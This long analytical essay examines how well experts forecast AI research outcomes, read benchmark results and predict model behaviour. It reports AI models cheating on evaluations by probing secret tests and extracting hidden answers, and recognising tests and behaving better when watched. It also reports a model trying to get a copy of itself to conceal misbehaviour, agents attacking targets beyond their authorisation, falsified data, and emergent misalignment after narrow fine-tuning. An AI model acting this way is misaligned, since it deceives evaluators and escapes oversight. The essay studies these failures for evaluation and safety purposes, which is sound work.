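Some individuals may be much better than the median. In the programming survey, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a best score of at least 60% by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panelists who turn out to be most accurate. Forecasters also revise their predictions in response to new evidence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring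 2026. All these forecasters had more time to think than most experts get in a crisis, and there is little reason to expect first impressions to be more accurate.

### Choosing the remedy that works

Forecasts about fixes are harder to find, but Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a similar skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed specialists in language processing pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 specialists, five for each of five topics, spent an average of nine minutes on a pair. About two-thirds of them had published on their assigned topic.

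The majority of the five specialists chose the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. The researchers had also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a tool for finding older papers. This system chose correctly in 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%).

With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 63% for the specialists and from about 50% to 77% for the system. The specialists may therefore have some skill, and a difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system was better. Counting only the best specialist on each topic gives 60%, but the researchers picked those people by their results on the same pairs, so luck probably inflates that figure.

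The specialists also lacked a strong common view. Each agreed with the majority 75% of the time on average, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. But mathematically complex ideas that had failed in practice often misled them, and this bias could matter in a crisis.

The larger test provides most of the evidence that usable cues exist. On 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Before training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Every pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, so the system could not simply remember the results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also reports 77% for a much smaller model. That model started at 20%, well below chance, so part of its improvement may have come from learning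 how to answer.

Papers tend to report new methods that beat old ones, so a system could score well by favoring the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, and it was right 63.6% of the time. That is lower than 77%, but it suggests that the system had learned more than which results tend to get published.

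So written descriptions of research ideas appear to contain signs of which ideas will work, but the specialists had not learned to use them. In terms of the lens model, the environment was more predictable than the specialists' accuracy suggests, and they used the cues poorly.

By October 2026, some models could make useful predictions without special training on past results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The researchers had tested 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning problems and could analyse 269 of them. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, had a correlation of 0.70 between its predictions and the outcomes, which means that a straight-line relationship between the two accounts for 49%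 of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. By a rough count, somewhat more than half the changes made the score worse, because the researchers had asked for harmful ideas as well as helpful ones. Someone who always predicted a worse score would have been right a little under 60% of the time, so the model made less than half as many errors as that person would have.

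It was worse at predicting the size of an effect. All five models underestimated big changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters because a fix that helps may still be too weak. Accuracy also varied greatly between problems. The same model had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed problem, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that both it and Claude Opus 5.5 expected to make the program worse, but the change improved the score by one standard deviation.

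Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once and tested no human experts, so their results don't show whether people would have done better. Neither they nor Wen and colleagues studied the hardest kind of remedy, which has to restrain a model that keeps looking for ways around it. A programming problem stays the same when someone changes the code, but the agents adapted to the July repairs, which probably makes success harder to predict.

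### Why experience teaches this slowly

Researchers call the judgment that these studies try to measure "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. These skills develop at different speeds because some give feedback sooner than others. Someone who fixes a bug learns within minutes whether the fix worked, and an experiment's design can often be judged within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was any good. A researcher who tries three ideas a year gets 30 results in a decade, while Wen and colleagues trained their system on 6,000.

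Researchers also get answers only about the ideas they try. They drop the ones they expect to fail, so they rarely discover that a rejected idea would have worked. Papers provide more examples, but successes are more likely to be published than failures. Researchers can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure, because a good idea may fail if they choose poor training settings or give up too soon. They need some conviction to continue through setbacks, and their confidence can grow well before their judgment improves. A good mentor helps by passing on lessons from more projects than a beginner has seen.

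Feedback on safety fixes is often worse. A developer under pressure will probably apply several fixes at once, and if the trouble stops, nobody can tell which one worked. Some predictions may never be confirmed or refuted. In the biology study, the median expert estimated that the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would be 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% with stronger protections on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. With an event this rare, even decades of observation would provide little evidence of whether the protections had reduced the risk by that much.

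In the TasteVal experiments, a person or a model proposed an experiment, a separate AI model ran it and reported the result, and the cycle repeated for up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt set the standard. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The researchers chose the tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results, so the figures describe judgment that is corrected after every experiment, not the ability to predict whether a single untested fix will work.

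In a crisis, if engineers can safely reproduce the failure in a few hours, they can learn more by testing several remedies on it than by asking their most experienced colleague which one to try. A remedy that works in a small test may still fail in the full system.

When there is no time for an experiment, it may help to ask experts whether the result is predictable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked natural scientists and AI models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The scientists were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. These figures are not comparable with the 48.9% in Wen and colleagues' study, because many *SciPredict* questions required a number or a written explanation instead of a choice between two options.

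The scientists were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They rated how well each result could be predicted without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The scientists' overall accuracy was so low that they must have given the highest ratings to only a small share of the questions.

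AI researchers may or may not have the same self-knowledge. Wen and colleagues asked their specialists for a choice and a reason, but published no ratings of this kind. A laboratory could find out with little effort by having its experts write down, before each fix is tried, what they expect to happen and how predictable they think the result is.

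## Can experts tell what a test result means?

Once a model exists, developers can test its abilities instead of predicting them. Whoever reads the results must then judge whether the score is right and what it implies outside the test. The score is right if the test ran as intended, the tasks were solvable, and the model actually solved the ones it passed. An evaluator can often check this within hours by reading the model's attempts or rerunning part of the test. Evidence about what the score implies outside the test, such as whether the model could automate AI research, may take months to arrive, may settle only part of the question, or may never come.

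### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes an expert and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

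chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

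| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not published |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figures are far apart because only a few long tasks determine where the curve bends. After a January update, METR's set had 228 tasks, 31 of which take an expert eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

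The misleading cue here was a pass from the automatic scorer. METR caught it during the evaluation, so this part of the correction was fast. But the test never established how capable the model was, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR still concluded, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. Using the trend as a base rate is reasonable, but it works least well for models that depart from the trend, which are the ones a safety team most needs to notice.

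### One model in two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, which suggested that these models were very poor at learning in unfamiliar surroundings.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the model had finished a Pokémon game and, by the company's account, solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what staff concluded from reading some of its attempts. At first they thought the model did not look very bright, as the benchmark's makers had thought of GPT-5.5. Then they noticed that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had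 to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

So the model's slow, confused play was a misleading cue, because much of it came from the software rather than from a limit of the model. OpenAI published its explanation on July 29, about four months after the benchmark came out. The company has an interest in higher scores, but other people can check the explanation by changing the same two settings.

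In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a setup that uses OpenAI's memory features. Both scores are correct. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard setup compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features.

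News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard setup, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison. The like-for-like improvement is still very large, and anyone who looked up the setups could have corrected the mistake in minutes.

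It is harder to say what even a perfect score implies about ability outside the test. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as progress towards general ability but does not claim that Astra can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. The designers misjudged even how AI would perform inside the games. Before the launch, they expected that AI would go on needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. About six months later, Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

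### Faulty tasks that reviewers missed

Errors in the tasks themselves can last longer. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model sees a description of the bug and has to change the program so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI built the benchmark by having experienced software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers per task, and keeping 500. It published the set in August 2024, and many AI developers used it to measure progress.

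In the six months to early 2026, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could have meant that models were improving more slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, a model that solved all of those and no others would have scored about 84%, only three points above the record.

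The audit also found an error that had raised the scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software, including a detail that the hidden tests required. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, so that material must have been in their training data. An expert looking at the total score could not have guessed whether this exposure had raised it more than the faulty tests had lowered it.

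The correction took 18 months. Three engineers per task had missed faults that six later found, perhaps because the later reviewers knew which tasks a strong model kept failing. If so, some faults become easy to find only after models can solve nearly everything else.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five software engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

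This time the misleading cue was fast improvement, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model, at 80.3%, must have passed some of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that they accepted incomplete solutions. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

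### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators can find a broken task by examining it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder for them to detect because the test may work perfectly and still mislead them.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in about 2% of test runs. More runs would average out random noise, but they won't correct this error, and they will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. If further training then lowers the result to 0.5%, the model may have become better behaved, or it may now recognise 95% of tests. An evaluator who sees less misbehaviour in tests after every round of training will come to trust the training in either case, which makes this environment wicked in Hogarth's sense.

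In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study in which they trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. These actions became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers then edited the reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief, and the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Awareness of being tested may therefore explain some of the improvement, but the researchers could not say how much.

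METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. The Hugging Face break-in, which began about two weeks later, showed that large-scale misbehaviour could escape OpenAI's notice for days. It does not refute METR's argument, which was about graver tendencies such as systematic power-seeking.

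METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. It could have got that result because it respects limits or because it recognises this kind of test.

Evaluators need other evidence to tell these apart. A model's written reasoning can help, provided developers do not train the model to make its reasoning look good. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. But METR also thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

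### Do users know how much AI helps them?

People who use a model every day have another kind of evidence, their own impression of what it can do. METR tested one such impression in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

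| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up, but they had a fair sense of which tasks were long and which were short. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

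Feedback probably explains the difference. Developers find out immediately how long a task took, but they do each task only once, with or without AI, and never see how long it would have taken the other way. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said the work took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for this.

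The trial was small, used tools from early 2025 and took place in large projects that the developers knew very well, so it does not show that current tools slow people down. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to update it with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

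METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. So the experiment missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks the real benefit has grown since early 2025. As AI became more useful, people's beliefs about it became harder to check, and METR had to rely more on the kind of impression that its first trial had discredited.

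Careful questions may reduce the error. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI to finish many extra tasks that they would never have thought worth doing without it. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have over-corrected. METR could examine public work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

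### Staff judgment and the research threshold

Impressions of this kind have helped Anthropic decide how dangerous its models are. Its safety policy has a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, and its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, have used staff surveys as evidence. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that the card for Claude Mythos reported a Slack poll of 130 people. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a complaint that one card reported a median twofold gain among heavy users and near-maximum scores on all its research tests. Such tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, so the decision depends more on the survey.

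Anthropic used a survey again in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR also points out that Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the other evidence included internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and much of it was unpublished.

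In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. When an estimate is this close to a round number, a small difference in judgment or wording determines whether the company appears to be above or below it.

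METR then spent about 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to unpublished results and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast the company's models improved on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

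In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because a faster individual is not the same as a faster company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Even if the estimate is right, the overall speedup could be much smaller. If AI makes half the work in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. A researcher's accurate estimate of their own speedup can therefore mislead someone who needs to know how much faster the whole project is going.

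More recent system cards also estimate the overall acceleration. The Claude Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times. METR says this is lower than its own figure because the card's estimate left out newer, unreleased models. This check is better than a poll, but the index covers tasks that are easy to score, so it may exaggerate real improvement.

Experienced people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it probably has, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. He promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown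 Calls* (2026)). Outsiders cannot judge who is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. METR says that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### What reading transcripts can settle

Experienced evaluators' judgment is much more trustworthy when they read transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. The signs of trouble are fairly stable. For instance, a model opens a file that contains the answers, or a sensible solution fails because of a name that nobody mentioned. Evaluators can read many transcripts in a year, and they can soon learn whether a suspicion was right by running the suspect code or changing the setup. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating this way before it published any estimate, and OpenAI's staff confirmed a suspicion about ARC-AGI-3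 by changing two settings.

Evaluators are better at noticing that something is wrong than at identifying the problem. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers' labels for the type of fault overlapped with those from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The engineers blamed weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Evaluators can also count only the cheating they detect, and some transcripts from OpenAI's July evaluations contained falsified passages.

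Transcripts can show how a model got its answers, but it can take a second run to find out whether the model could have produced them unaided. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built an AI agent to read attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. Someone who had only read the transcripts and threw out those successes would have lowered the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor sealed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again, the model scored 73.0%, which showed that it could produce most of the fixes unaided.

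## Can experts predict how a model will behave in a new situation?

A test shows how a model behaved in the situations that evaluators chose. Whoever decides to restart training or release the model also has to predict what it will do in other situations, and the difficulty depends on what is new. Prediction is easiest when both the model and the kind of request are familiar. Someone who uses one model all day gets thousands of chances to guess how it will answer, and sees each answer within seconds. The same model is harder to predict in rare or unfamiliar conditions, because users seldom see it there. A newly trained model is hard to predict because most of what users expect from it comes from their experience with other models.

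### Familiar requests

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about a model from its answers. They asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects including law and arithmetic.

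People did not revise their estimates at all for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but the revisions they did make followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that looked only at whether the model being judged had answered correctly. People also seemed to react more to mistakes, since BERT's predictions imply that they revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

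These consistent expectations were often wrong. People tend to assume that a model that can do something hard can also do something easier, as they would with a person. After Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, participants were more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got that question wrong.

To measure how costly such errors are, Vafa and colleagues scored each expectation as follows:

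score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will answer correctly. The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. At α = 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong. At α = 99, it suits someone who needs to be 99% sure the model is right before using it. The researchers then scaled the average score so that 1 is perfect.

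GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at α = 1 (0.57) and the worst at α = 99 (0.379). This reversal is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, because all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at α = 99. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that they would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right.

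The participants had little chance to do better, because they saw one answer at a time from an unnamed model and most finished within about 15 minutes. The results describe untrained first impressions of models that are now old, so they may not apply to an engineer who has used one model every day for months and seen thousands of its mistakes. Such an engineer comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, at least for mistakes that show up immediately.

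Models can misjudge their own abilities, so asking them is not an easy alternative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chances of solving 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. All overestimated their success rates, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

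### When narrow training has broad effects

Familiarity with a model can mislead experts after a small change in its training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

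They called this effect emergent misalignment. The insecure code alone did not cause it. When the requests in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly harmful.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising. Because they did not know which results were real, hindsight could not have made the outcome seem obvious. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts did not already expect this effect.

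The survey does not show how accurately experts usually predict model behaviour. A strange result gave the researchers a reason to run it, and nobody runs such surveys for the many experiments that turn out as expected. A surprising result also doesn't prove that the experts judged badly. If they give each of 20 unrelated results a 5% chance and one happens, it will surprise them even though their estimates were well calibrated. To measure their skill, researchers would need to record experts' probabilities for many experiments, including routine ones, before anyone knew the results.

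Later experiments produced the effect with other kinds of data, at very different rates. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data. The training data does not have to be harmful. In *Position* (2026), models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% of the time after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. Other researchers had found a rate of 4.0% with deliberately misaligned code.

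Some of this variation comes from how researchers measure misalignment. In the *Position* experiments, another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. A different judge, cutoff or set of questions would give a different rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing eight models and thirteen sets of training data on one benchmark. Susceptibility still varied widely and had no clear relationship to a model's size, which is one of the first cues an expert might use. Some models with similar overall rates also differed greatly in which behaviours had changed. But the researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

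Better cues may exist inside the models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they processed the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. These measurements helped predict how well aligned the models' answers would be after fine-tuning. Someone who sees only a model's answers does not have this information, so more practice with those answers would not teach them to use it.

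Researchers learned from published experiments that narrow training can have broad effects, so there is reason to test widely after a hurried fix in a crisis. Engineers who fine-tune a model to stop one kind of misconduct will naturally check whether that misconduct has stopped. But the model's answers on unrelated subjects may have changed too, and the emergent misalignment experiments suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which ones.

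### Behaviour too rare to learn from

A model can also misbehave in ordinary conditions, but so seldom that its users never see it. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 requests, the chance of missing it in 1,000 independent trials is:

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 99%

Suppose a model behaves a certain way in one of every 100,000 requests. Someone who has run 1,000 trials without seeing the behavior will feel that the model never does it. But if the model handles a billion requests a day, it would do it about 10,000 times daily. A tester would need roughly 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

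A careful reader can also miss more common behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Someone who had read 10 transcripts at random would have had a 41% chance of seeing no such action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, so experience with the other models would have been little help in predicting them.

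*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a small test. A request has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour even if it has not done so yet. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same request, or calculate the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Even if a thousand requests all get harmless answers, the tester can still obtain a probability for each one, and some will be much higher than others.

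The method uses only the ten highest. As a test grows, its most dangerous request tends to become more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular curve. They convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the most dangerous requests, this score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

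As a simplified example with two points, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. Making the request ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests, a chance of about one in 460, and −1.78 for the most dangerous of 100,000, a chance of about one in 60. The tester has seen no misbehaviour, but can forecast that a larger set will probably contain a request that produces it fairly often.

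Jones and colleagues checked the method by generating 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared forecasts from small samples of these requests with results from much larger samples. They also tested whether instructions given to a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into multiples of the true value. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the sampled requests instead of concentrating on the highest scores.

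| Forecast | Error using the ten highest values | Error using the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the single most dangerous request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Share of requests likely to produce a key piece of dangerous information | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

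Forecast errors for the single most dangerous request varied widely around the average. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases and off by more than that in the other 28%. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A low forecast can lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe. In a smaller but more realistic experiment with complete answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

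An estimate that is off by a factor of 6 or even 50 may still be useful if the alternative is to assume that an unseen behaviour never happens. But the largest samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, and a popular model may receive millions of times as many requests as a test contains. The method also relies on later requests resembling the tested ones, but real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. It can estimate how often a misbehaviour occurs only after somebody has thought to look for it.

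### How long intuition about a model lasts

Lessons drawn from one model can fail for its successor. In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which models worked on hard cybersecurity tasks and could attack targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A forecaster who expected Astra to complete these attacks as often as Sol would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than four.

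The same forecaster would have made the opposite mistake on OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face incident, where Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also favour Astra. For example, in simulated office work without special instructions about when to ask permission, the share of tasks with a misaligned outcome fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of one task, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Predicting that the newer model would behave better would therefore have been right on most of these tests but wrong on AISI's.

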